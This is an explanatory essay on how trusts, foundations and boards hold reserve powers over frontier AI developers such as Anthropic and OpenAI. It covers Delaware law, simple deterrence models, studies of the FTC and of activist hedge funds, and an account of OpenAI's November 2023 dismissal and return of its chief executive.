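# Reserve Powers and Nominal Control in the Governance of Frontier AI Developers

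## What reserve powers are and how companies divide control

A reserve power is a legal power to intervene in an organisation, held for exceptional occasions by a person or body that does not run it. Heads of state have reserve powers over elected governments, and several governments have them over their central banks. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar arrangement. A charitable foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and a trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The managers of each company, rather than the foundation or the trust, have operational control. They make the day-to-day decisions, such as how to train models and which engineers to hire, and have the staff, information and budget to carry them out.

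Outsiders would most like to know who can stop a company with such a structure, and by what act. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) took up this question in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, in the week of November 2026 when Anthropic listed its shares, and the two legal scholars he interviewed could answer only part of it. One difficulty is that the holder of a reserve power (the trust, foundation, owner or government that has it) may never use it. The holder's control may then be nominal, meaning that it exists in legal documents but affects no decisions. Or managers may drop plans they expect the holder to oppose, so that the power affects decisions without being used. The two cases look much the same from outside.

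### Shareholders, directors and managers

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statute sets the default rules. Shareholders elect the board of directors, ordinarily once a year. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate, or charter, is the founding document that a company files with the state, and the bylaws are more detailed internal rules subordinate to it. Within the bylaws, the board also chooses the officers and decides how long they serve, so it can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Managers make the remaining decisions.

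A shareholder who thinks a product is dangerous cannot order the company to withdraw it. A teaching text on Open Casebook calls shareholders' rights to oversee operations "attenuated". Shareholders can vote for different directors, and a majority of them can usually remove the directors in office without giving a reason. Some major transactions also need their consent, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. But directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note on Delaware law, so a shareholder who has put someone on the board has no right to dictate that person's vote.

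A company's charter can separate voting power from economic ownership. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the charter sets another number. The charter can also create a class of shares that elects particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Investors can therefore own nearly all of a company's economic value while someone with no financial stake chooses most of the board. Anthropic's trust holds shares of this kind, which elect a majority of directors and carry no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

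### Companies, foundations and trusts with a stated purpose

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both PBCs. The duty is loose, because under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before Anthropic's listing,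 2% of the company would be worth about $30 billion.

Delaware courts normally expect a board that sells control of a company to seek the highest price, a standard called Revlon after an earlier case. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided in July 2026, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that it could not apply this standard to the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), because the statute requires them to weigh other interests too. PBC status therefore allows directors to give up revenue for the sake of safety, but it hardly compels them to, and it gives outsiders no way to stop what the company does.

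A charitable foundation has no shareholders. Its board must devote the foundation's assets to a charitable purpose, and in many foundations the sitting directors choose their successors. A foundation can still control a company by owning and voting its shares. Public officials have some leverage over foundations. In an October 2025 memorandum, California's attorney general obtained commitments from OpenAI as a condition of not opposing the company's restructuring.

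An ordinary trust has trustees, who look after property, and beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court if they do it badly. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, makes such a trust valid and provides for an "enforcer" in the beneficiaries' place, whom the trust's terms name or, failing that, the Court of Chancery appoints. The terms can also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. Anthropic's trust is of this type. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to design the trust in 2023, lists the company and groups of long-standing shareholders among those who may enforce it. A member of the public who thought the trustees too timid would have no obvious way to take them to court.

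### The kinds of reserve power

Reserve powers differ in what they act on, and so in how much has to happen between the holder's act and a changed decision.

A halt power is the power to stop or delay a particular act, such as the release of a model. Using it takes one step, because managers must comply once the holder gives the order. A safety committee of OpenAI's foundation has a power of this kind. A right of prior approval can block the same acts, but it requires managers to ask the holder and wait, so the act cannot proceed if the holder says nothing. Under a halt power, the act goes ahead unless the holder notices the plan in time and objects.

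Either right can rest on the charter or, if the holder is a shareholder, on a contract with the company. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, agreed in 2014 that its founder must approve certain corporate actions in advance. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that such terms impermissibly constrained the board, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*. The state's legislature responded that year with a provision that expressly lets companies grant shareholders approval rights by contract, as Law360's *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into Dexit Debate* explains. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling in January 2026, but only because the plaintiff had sued too late, nine years after the parties signed, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation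 of Stockholder Agreement* (2026). A contractual halt power therefore rests on the 2024 provision, since the Supreme Court did not decide whether the older law allowed one.

An override power, which also works in one step, lets the holder direct an otherwise independent body to adopt a given policy, or annul that body's decision. It requires more of the holder than a halt power does, because the holder must decide on a policy before imposing it. Governments can override some central banks. Override powers are rarer in companies, although under Delaware law a charter could give some of the board's powers to another person.

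The holder of the appointment power, the power to choose and remove directors, needs at least three steps to get a decision carried out. The holder changes the directors, the new board votes, and the chief executive either carries out the vote or is replaced by someone who will. At each step, the people involved can refuse because of their own judgment or duties.

The power to consent to changes in the founding documents is unusual because it needs no further step to take effect. If the holder refuses, the amendment fails. But the power covers only amendments, and a company can release any number of models without amending its charter. It is mostly useful for protecting the other reserve powers, because it stops managers or investors from removing them from the documents. That protection works only if there is no other way to amend the documents. Morley and colleagues explain that under Anthropic's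 original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' agreement.

Enforcement in court takes the longest. Someone with the right to sue must file a claim, produce evidence, persuade a judge and then make sure the company obeys the order. In *Drakes Landing*, which has a 2025 case number, the court ruled in July 2026. A judge can preserve the status quo in the meantime, but the claimant must first show a probable breach of duty, which the PBC standard makes difficult.

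### A release planned for next week

Suppose a company has seven directors, and a trust's only power is to elect four of them. The trustees learn that managers will release a new model in seven days, and the trustees think the model is unsafe.

The trustees' quickest course is to telephone the four directors and persuade them. If that fails, they have to replace them. The Delaware Code's *Consent of stockholders or members in lieu of meeting* (2021) lets shareholders act by signed consent, without a meeting or prior notice, unless the charter forbids it. The trust owns every share of its class, so it can sign alone and could have four new directors in office by Tuesday. If the charter does forbid it, the trust needs a meeting. Only the board or someone authorised by the charter or bylaws can call a special meeting, so the directors whom the trust wants to remove might decide when it takes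 place. A staggered board, whose members serve overlapping terms of up to three years, is a further obstacle. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can remove its members only for cause, and a disagreement about a safety test is hard to present as misconduct.

Suppose the charter is helpful and the trust has four candidates ready. Once appointed, the new directors must act as a board. They can meet by telephone, and four of seven directors make a quorum. But a board decides by a majority of those present, so if the other three directors attend and favour the release, all four of the trust's directors must vote to stop it or the motion fails.

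A new director may well have doubts about releasing the system. But the new directors took office on Tuesday and must make an informed decision by the weekend about a system they have never seen, using evidence from the managers who want to release it. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, so the safest course for a nervous newcomer is to accept those reports. Public benefit corporation law does not prevent directors from voting to halt the release, as long as they have informed themselves and have no conflict of interest, but reading test results and questioning the safety staff takes days.

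If the board votes to halt on Friday, it instructs the chief executive to hold the release. The board can dismiss a chief executive who refuses, but it must then find a successor whom the engineers will obey, possibly while employees and investors push for the old one's return, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The trust cannot bypass the board and dismiss the chief executive itself. On NDTV Profit's reading of the prospectus in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic's trust could not do so either, because it exercises its authority by influencing who sits on the board.

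The trust can therefore prevail if it has prepared in advance and meets no resistance. If it acts a few days late, the harm depends on the kind of release, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that the public has already downloaded.

### What makes a power usable

Much of what decided the outcome that week is not written in any charter. The trustees had to hear of the release in time, and they needed someone who could tell them whether the safety tests were sound. They also needed money for lawyers, advice from people outside the company, and four candidates willing to join the board on a day's notice and start a dispute.

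Governing documents can secure some of the information that trustees need. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic's trustees receive advance notice of certain key board actions and may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse a request in order to protect confidential customer information, or if meeting it would take clearly unreasonable effort. These terms are generous compared with those of an ordinary shareholder, but the trustees still depend on the company for much of what they would need in a dispute with it. They may also receive no notice of a release that managers approve without a board vote.

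It is harder to draft rules that ensure a holder is willing to use its powers. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of Anthropic's five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, worried that many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the commercial company, where the prospect of profit may sway them. She added that the law requires companies to publish little about their governance. Outsiders can therefore read a holder's rights in a prospectus but have almost no way to judge whether it could use them within a week.

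The argument for dividing control is that managers have the expertise and must move fast, but someone with no stake in the revenue should be able to stop them when commercial pressure distorts their judgment. However, a holder of reserve powers who is distant enough from the company to be independent may know too little to recognise when to use them. The arrangement may then reassure regulators and the public without restraining managers, unless managers change their plans because they expect the holder to object.

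## How an unused power can change behaviour

Managers may drop a plan because they expect the holder of a reserve power to object. Whether they do depends on what the holder knows and on what the managers believe the holder would do. Economists have mostly studied the holder's knowledge, while political scientists have mostly studied the managers' expectations.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They argued that a subordinate can have real authority because he is better informed than the superior who may overrule him. If he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, she will approve his proposal because she would probably choose something worse herself.

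Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as the management. At the start neither knows which of several projects is good. The principal's favourite project would bring her a profit of B. The agent's favourite would bring him a private benefit, perhaps prestige or an easier job, and would bring her αB on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choice serves her. The principal's investigation reveals the projects' values to her with probability E, and the agent's reveals them to him with probability e. If she learns them, she picks her own favourite. If only he learns them, she approves his favourite. If neither does, no project goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB.

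Suppose that a foundation can judge one proposal in five for itself (E = 0.2) and managers can judge four in five (e = 0.8). Although the foundation formally controls every decision, it then decides 20% of cases and the managers decide 64%, while the other 16% lead to no action.

Aghion and Tirole showed that real authority moves towards the agent when the principal oversees too many activities or a decision is urgent. A principal who has little time before a product becomes obsolete investigates briefly and then approves. Both conditions could easily arise at an AI developer whose trustees have other jobs and whose competitor is about to release a model.

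The arrangement called contingent delegation comes closest to a halt power. The agent starts a project without asking, and the principal can stop it afterwards, but stopping it also harms her. She therefore steps in only if the project would harm her more, and lets stand many decisions that she would have made differently. Impeachment of a president is one example. A superior with many subordinates may also build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, which encourages them to take the initiative on the rest. If the holder of a halt power has this reputation, observers have little reason to think the holder weak for doing nothing about a minor dispute.

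In the model, close supervision makes the agent put less work into finding good projects, because he expects the principal to overrule him. If their interests diverge enough, he also does better by withholding what he knows, because the information would help her overrule him. Managers might therefore tell a foundation less if it intervenes often.

### Anticipated reactions

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the agent proposes what he likes and then learns whether the principal objects. Many managers would not propose something they expected the principal to reject. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and devoted a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963) to influence and this rule.

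Friedrich had introduced the rule in the 1930s with a story about the British Foreign Office. Someone asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe answered that it had forced the Office to change course only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a proposed move, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to retreat.

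In its original form, Friedrich's rule applied only where someone had been seen using their power. He said that where we observe one or more cases of someone forcing a decision to be changed, that person probably influences many other decisions too. The Foreign Office remembered such a case in Venezuela. If managers have never seen a holder use its power, the rule does not justify assuming that they fear it.

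He also did not think that anticipation always led to good decisions. He blamed Britain's hesitation before the First World War partly on the foreign secretary's fear of how the Liberal public would react. Managers respond to the objection they imagine, so they may give up plans that the holder of the power would have approved.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz made a related argument about studies of local politics, which looked for power in the decisions people made. A researcher who examines only decisions misses the proposals that nobody put forward.

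### When the threat is large enough to deter

A small model gives the conditions under which an unused power restrains a manager. Suppose that a manager wants to release an AI model before the safety tests are complete, and that the holder would object. The manager gains g if the release goes ahead and loses L if the holder stops it. Write q for the chance that the holder stops it. Proceeding then brings an expected gain of (1 − q)g and an expected loss of qL. The manager refrains when the loss is larger, which happens when

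q > g/(g + L).

Three things must happen before the holder has stopped the release. The holder must detect the plan, then act on it, and the action must survive attempts at reversal, the undoing of an exercised power by its targets or their allies. OpenAI's dismissed chief executive achieved a reversal when he returned to his post in November 2023. So

q = (chance of detection) × (chance the holder acts) × (chance the action is not reversed).

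The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates for any company. With g = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.20.

| Chance of detection | Chance the holder acts | Chance of no reversal | q | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.27 | Refrains |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.16 | Proceeds |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.21 | Barely refrains |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.14 | Proceeds |

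In the top row, the holder stops the release only about one time in four, which is enough to deter the manager. If the chance of detection falls to 0.3, the manager goes ahead, even though the holder's determination and the charter have not changed. Because the chances multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a near-zero value for another. Managers who feel threatened can also lower q before proceeding, by telling the holder less or by winning over investors who would help them reverse a decision.

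The kinds of reserve power differ on both sides of the inequality. A right of prior approval raises the chance of detection to 1, as long as managers obey it, which would make q 0.54 in the illustration. A halt power is quick, but it may delay the manager by only a few weeks. If L is 5 instead of 40, the threshold rises to 0.67, which is above 0.54, so even prior approval would not deter the manager from submitting the plan. The appointment power threatens the manager with dismissal, but it takes more steps, which leaves more chances for reversal. A holder with both powers can halt the release quickly and still put the manager's job at risk.

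### The holder's calculation

So far the chance that the holder acts has been a fixed number. But the holder also weighs costs, and fear of reversal is one of them. Let the holder value a successful intervention at b. Any intervention costs c in legal fees and damaged relations, and a reversed one costs a further k, because the winners may remove the holder's allies from the board or rewrite the charter. If s is the chance of no reversal, the holder acts when

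sb > c + (1 − s)k.

Again as an illustration, suppose b = 20 and c = 4, with k = 20 for a bold holder and k = 60 for a cautious one. When s is 0.9, both act, because the benefit of 18 exceeds the expected cost, which is 6 for the bold holder and 10 for the cautious one. When s falls to 0.7, the benefit falls to 14. The bold holder still acts, at an expected cost of 10, but the cautious one stays silent because its expected cost is 22.

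When reversal becomes more likely, a manager who does not know which kind of holder they face will therefore lower both the chance of no reversal and the chance that the holder acts. In the table, lowering the chance of no reversal from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves q just above the threshold. If the manager also lowers the chance that the holder acts from 0.6 to 0.4, q falls to 0.14 and deterrence fails. These expectations can sustain themselves, because employees and investors organise against a holder they expect to give way, and a holder that expects them to organise has more reason to give way.

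The model simplifies a good deal by giving the manager a known payoff and no taste for risk, and by assuming that everybody knows in advance which acts the holder would dislike. Aghion and Tirole point out that more monitoring improves conduct when the wrong act is clear beforehand, as with embezzlement. In their own model, nobody knows at first which project is best, and monitoring can discourage useful work. A rule against releasing an AI model before certain tests are complete resembles the embezzlement case. Under a general duty to release models "responsibly", managers would find it much harder to anticipate which acts the holder would dislike.

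### What non-use can mean

Suppose a trust has held the power to replace directors for ten years without using it. Either q has been above the threshold all that time or it has been close to zero, and the trust's record would be the same in both cases.

The managers' conduct would differ, but an outsider who sees a company release a model does not know whether the trust disliked the release. An outsider who sees no release does not know whether the managers wanted one. The trust and the managers may also agree, especially if the trust chose directors who hired like-minded executives. The trust would then have influenced the company through its appointments, rather than through the managers' fear of what it might do.

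Counting interventions is a poor way to measure control. Aghion and Tirole mention the number of times superiors overrule their agents as one possible measure of real authority, but warn that researchers must correct for self-censorship, because agents do not propose projects they know will be rejected. The size of that correction is hard to determine.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

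Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tried to solve this problem for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency. In the 1970s the FTC brought cases against large oil and cereal companies, investigated professions from undertakers to opticians, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people thought it was out of control. Congress had seldom held oversight hearings, and its members often knew little about what regulatory agencies did.

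In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran (1982) argued that rare congressional hearings were equally consistent with firm control. Congress could reward agencies through their budgets, influence appointments and have its staff monitor agencies informally, while keeping hearings as a "club behind the door" for agencies that misbehaved. The better the threat worked, the less often Congress would need to carry it out.

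The number of hearings could not settle the matter, so Weingast and Moran looked at whether the FTC's choice of cases followed the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC issues. In data for 1964 to 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, a larger share of the FTC's cases fell under a newer consumer law on truth in lending, and a smaller share fell under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protected small businesses.

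After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC could not change course as quickly. It had many proceedings under way, and its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff to the Senate committee in its activist years. Congress held hostile hearings in 1979, and over the next two years it stopped the rule on children's advertising and the most controversial investigations. On Weingast and Moran's reading, Congress had to use its powers over the FTC because its own wishes had changed suddenly, and its earlier inaction had been a sign of control.

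Terry Moe, another political scientist, rejected both the theory and the evidence. According to adambrown.info's *Moe*, a set of notes on his article, he objected that the theory assumes Congress is in control and then describes how control might work. This shows that control is possible but gives no reason to expect it. Moe also complained that the approach paid too little attention to other institutions that influence agencies. Weingast and Moran answered critics of the FTC study in 1986, in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice*, and other economists accepted their result. *Bureaucratic Structure and Congressional Control*, by Tollison, Goff and a co-author, cites the study as showing that the membership of oversight committees influences agencies' policies.

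The study establishes that a lack of hearings is poor evidence of a lack of influence. It is weaker evidence that the FTC feared hearings. A popular consumer movement could have changed the views of senators and commissioners at the same time, and Pertschuk's career suggests that the committee and the agency shared staff and convictions. Congress could also influence the FTC through budgets, new legislation and daily contact between staff. A trust whose sole power is to replace directors depends much more heavily on the threat of using it.

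### When silence weakens a power

Managers and outsiders learn about the holder of a reserve power by watching it. They can learn from its inaction only if there was an occasion to use the power, meaning an event that falls within the power's purpose.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that observers give a probability of 0.6 to the holder being willing to use its power. A willing holder would act on 0.7 of occasions, since it might sometimes miss the event or have a good private reason for restraint. An unwilling holder never acts. Now an occasion arises and the holder does nothing. A willing holder would have stayed silent with probability 0.3 and an unwilling one with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the holder is willing is

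(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.18/0.58 = 0.31.

After a second missed occasion, the same calculation starts from 0.31 and gives a 0.12 probability that the holder is willing to use the power. Two missed occasions are therefore enough for observers who thought the holder was probably willing to conclude that it very likely is not.

If ten years pass without any occasion for use, both kinds of holder stay silent with probability 1. The silence therefore gives observers no evidence about which kind of holder they face, and the probability remains 0.6. Age alone does not weaken the power in this calculation, though constitutional lawyers debate whether a power can lose its force through long disuse (desuetude).

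Many events fall between these cases because people disagree about whether they called for using the power. If observers think there is an even chance that a disputed release fell within the power's purpose, they would expect a willing holder to stay silent with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Silence then lowers their belief that the holder is willing only from 0.6 to 0.49. Vague criteria therefore protect a timid holder's reputation, but they also make it harder for a willing holder to warn managers in advance.

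If the holder misses one occasion to act, managers can become more likely to go ahead on the next. In this example, 0.6 is the chance that the holder is willing to act at all, so the chance that it acts on a given occasion is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. For a less tempting act than before, with g = 5 and L = 40, the threshold is 0.11. If the chance of detection is 0.5 and the chance of no reversal is 0.9, q, the product of these three chances, begins at 0.19 and the manager refrains. After one missed occasion, q falls to about 0.10, which is below the threshold, and the manager proceeds.

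A strong power can keep its reputation for a long time without being tested, because managers who believe in it avoid giving the holder a reason to use it. They therefore never find out whether they were right. A new chief executive who is less cautious, or who knows the trustees personally, might try a small provocation first to see how they respond. If the holder uses the power and its opponents reverse the action, observers learn that the holder was willing to act, but they also think its next action is less likely to stand.

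### Companies that change before an activist arrives

Researchers can study deterrence more directly where many similar organisations face different levels of the same threat. Listed companies facing activist hedge funds are one example. These funds buy a stake in a company and press its managers for changes, typically higher payouts to shareholders or less spending on new projects. Directors who resist may lose their seats.

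*Governance under the Gun* (Gantchev, Gredil and Jotikasthira, 2018) examines whether companies that no activist had targeted changed their policies when the risk of being targeted rose. It covers activist campaigns in the United States from 1997 to 2011, with 905 cases of a company becoming a target in a given year and a wider panel of 45,357 company-years.

Activists choose industries that may be changing anyway, so simply comparing threatened industries with unthreatened ones would mislead. Gantchev and colleagues therefore measured the threat to an industry by the new money available to activist funds. They assumed that each fund with large inflows from investors would spread the money across industries in the same proportions as its earlier holdings. Within each industry, they separated companies whose directors were likely to feel the threat from those whose directors were not. They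 classed a director as likely to feel it if he or she had taken the same degree at the same school, within a year, as a director of a company that activists had targeted in another industry in the previous two years. They reasoned that such a director would have heard how unpleasant a campaign can be.

When the threat from activists in an industry rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, companies with well-connected directors increased their leverage (debt relative to company size) by 0.8% more than other companies over two years, and their payouts to shareholders by 0.4% more. They also cut capital spending by 0.4% more and cash holdings by 0.6% more. These effects were about 35% to 80% as large as the changes at companies that activists had actually targeted. The market value of the well-connected companies also rose by about 2.4% more over three years.

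Several details fit deterrence better than general good management. Companies mostly corrected the policies on which they lagged behind their peers. Leverage rose by about 1.2% at companies that had borrowed less than their industry's median, and by a statistically insignificant 0.3% at the rest. The effects appeared mainly at companies whose shares traded easily, which activists prefer because they can build a stake without attracting attention. The effect disappeared when Gantchev and colleagues counted directors as connected if they had attended the same school more than two years apart, so a shared school background does not explain it.

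The result is surprising because the threat was so small. Activists targeted an average company in about 2% of years, and in about 4% when the threat was in its top quarter. In the deterrence model, a q of 0.04 deters only if the manager stands to lose more than 24 times what the forbidden act would bring. Gantchev and colleagues suggest that cautious executives will give up some comforts, such as a large reserve of cash, to protect their jobs and reputations. But executives at threatened companies did not accept significantly lower pay, so they seem to have made the concessions they minded least.

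When the threat rose, companies that had already improved also saw a smaller increase in their risk of becoming targets than others did. Cancelling the increase entirely took an improvement of about two standard deviations. Gantchev and colleagues urge caution about this finding, because policies, share prices and the activists' choices all influence one another. They also acknowledge that their method cannot rule out every other explanation for the main result.

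Competition is an alternative explanation. Aslan and Kumar reported in 2016 that activism harms the rivals of targeted companies, because a target that improves takes business from them, and that rivals' shares lose about 1.4% on average. A company losing business this way might cut costs even if it didn't fear activists. Gantchev and colleagues reply that companies with well-connected and poorly connected directors sold products equally similar to those of the targets. They also found the same changes in the side businesses of diversified companies, where competition in the main industry should matter less. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole effect to competition, though both competition and the threat of activism may have contributed.

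The study is good evidence that managers respond to a threat that nobody has yet carried out against them. But activists launched campaigns every year, including against people these managers knew, and directors could ask old classmates what it was like. Managers also know that an activist fund has a motive to act, because it profits from a successful campaign. A charitable foundation or a trust gains no money from stopping a release, and it may be the only holder of its kind that the managers have ever dealt with. If nobody has ever used such a power, the activist evidence offers little support for assuming that it deters.

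### Signs of deterrence

An observer with access to internal records could look for plans that managers changed after consulting the holder. The most useful record would contain a dated proposal, the holder's objection and a revised proposal that required a sacrifice from the managers, such as a lost month of sales. A revision that sacrifices little is weaker evidence, because managers who expect an objection can put something disposable into the first draft and then give it up. Managers will also have dropped some ideas before consulting anyone because they expected an objection. The holder's files won't show these ideas, but early drafts and the recollections of former staff may.

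The timing of information is easier to check. If managers send the holder test results while they can still change a release date, they either want its opinion or fear the consequences of leaving it out. If the results arrive the evening before the launch, the holder can do little except approve. Aghion and Tirole make the same point about company directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report and usually have to accept it. Early information also makes evasion easier to detect, so a manager who hopes to evade the holder has a reason to delay it. A contract may require early disclosure, however, and an observer should then ask whether managers also answer follow-up questions when they have no contractual duty to do so.

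The strongest evidence of whether a holder is willing to use its power is how it acts when an occasion to use it arises, since willing and unwilling holders then behave differently. Without using its largest power, a holder might demand further tests, take outside advice or ask the board to postpone a decision, and any of these would distinguish it from a holder that did nothing. If it decides not to intervene, it can publish its reasons so that readers can judge whether it examined the problem. Observers do best to write down in advance which events would count as occasions, such as a release that breaches the company's own safety policy, because afterwards both the managers and an embarrassed holder have an interest in saying that the power was never meant for that kind of event.

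## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had agreed terms for his return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The episode is unusually well documented. Former directors have given interviews about it, and several participants testified in 2026 in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk against the company and Altman.

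### A board with full legal control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for ever larger models, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a commercial company under its control and capped the profits investors could take from it. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and another $10 billion in 2023.

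The nonprofit's board controlled the commercial company. The board's directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME explains, and the independent directors held no shares. Investors could not vote for directors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. The board could dismiss the chief executive directly in a single vote, a power that a trust limited to electing directors does not have.

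The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The board had not replaced three directors who left earlier that year, so four votes made a majority.

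### What the directors had learned

According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner testified that the dismissal began with Sutskever, who contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also had doubts. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever spent a year gathering evidence for a 52-page document on Altman's conduct and sent it only to the three independent directors.

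*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes how Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said that he did not benefit from it.

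In October 2023 the conflict became personal, over a paper Toner had co-written that seemed to favour OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* transcribes an interview in which she accused Altman of lying to other directors after the paper to try to push her off the board.

By then the directors doubted that they could do their job. Toner had found out about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and she testified that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board knowing little. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that the directors did not get the information they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing. They had complete formal authority but depended on the chief executive for most of what they knew.

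### From 17 to 22 November

The four directors voted on Thursday 16 November to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive, and told Murati that night. Altman heard the news on a video call at noon on Friday. Brockman was not on the call, according to his own account, reported by O'Brien (2023) for the Associated Press. Altman joined from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for a Formula 1 race. Sutskever told him that he was being dismissed and that an announcement would follow shortly, and Altman asked how he could help. These details come from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

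The board said in its announcement that day (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. It also said Brockman would lose the chairmanship but stay at the company, and that it expected "a seamless transition" under Murati. Brockman resigned within hours. Three senior researchers followed, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

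On Saturday an OpenAI executive told staff in a memo that the board had not acted because of malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Employees still had no example of what had caused the dismissal. Altman was at his house in San Francisco, running what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile". He says he first meant to accept the decision, but his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day, according to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

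The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but it did not happen. Sutskever told lawyers in a 2025 deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had previously run the streaming site Twitch. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that Altman texted Murati during this period to ask whether things were going in a good or a bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

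Late on Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate both men and then resign. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed at first, and the number soon passed 700. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days before, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

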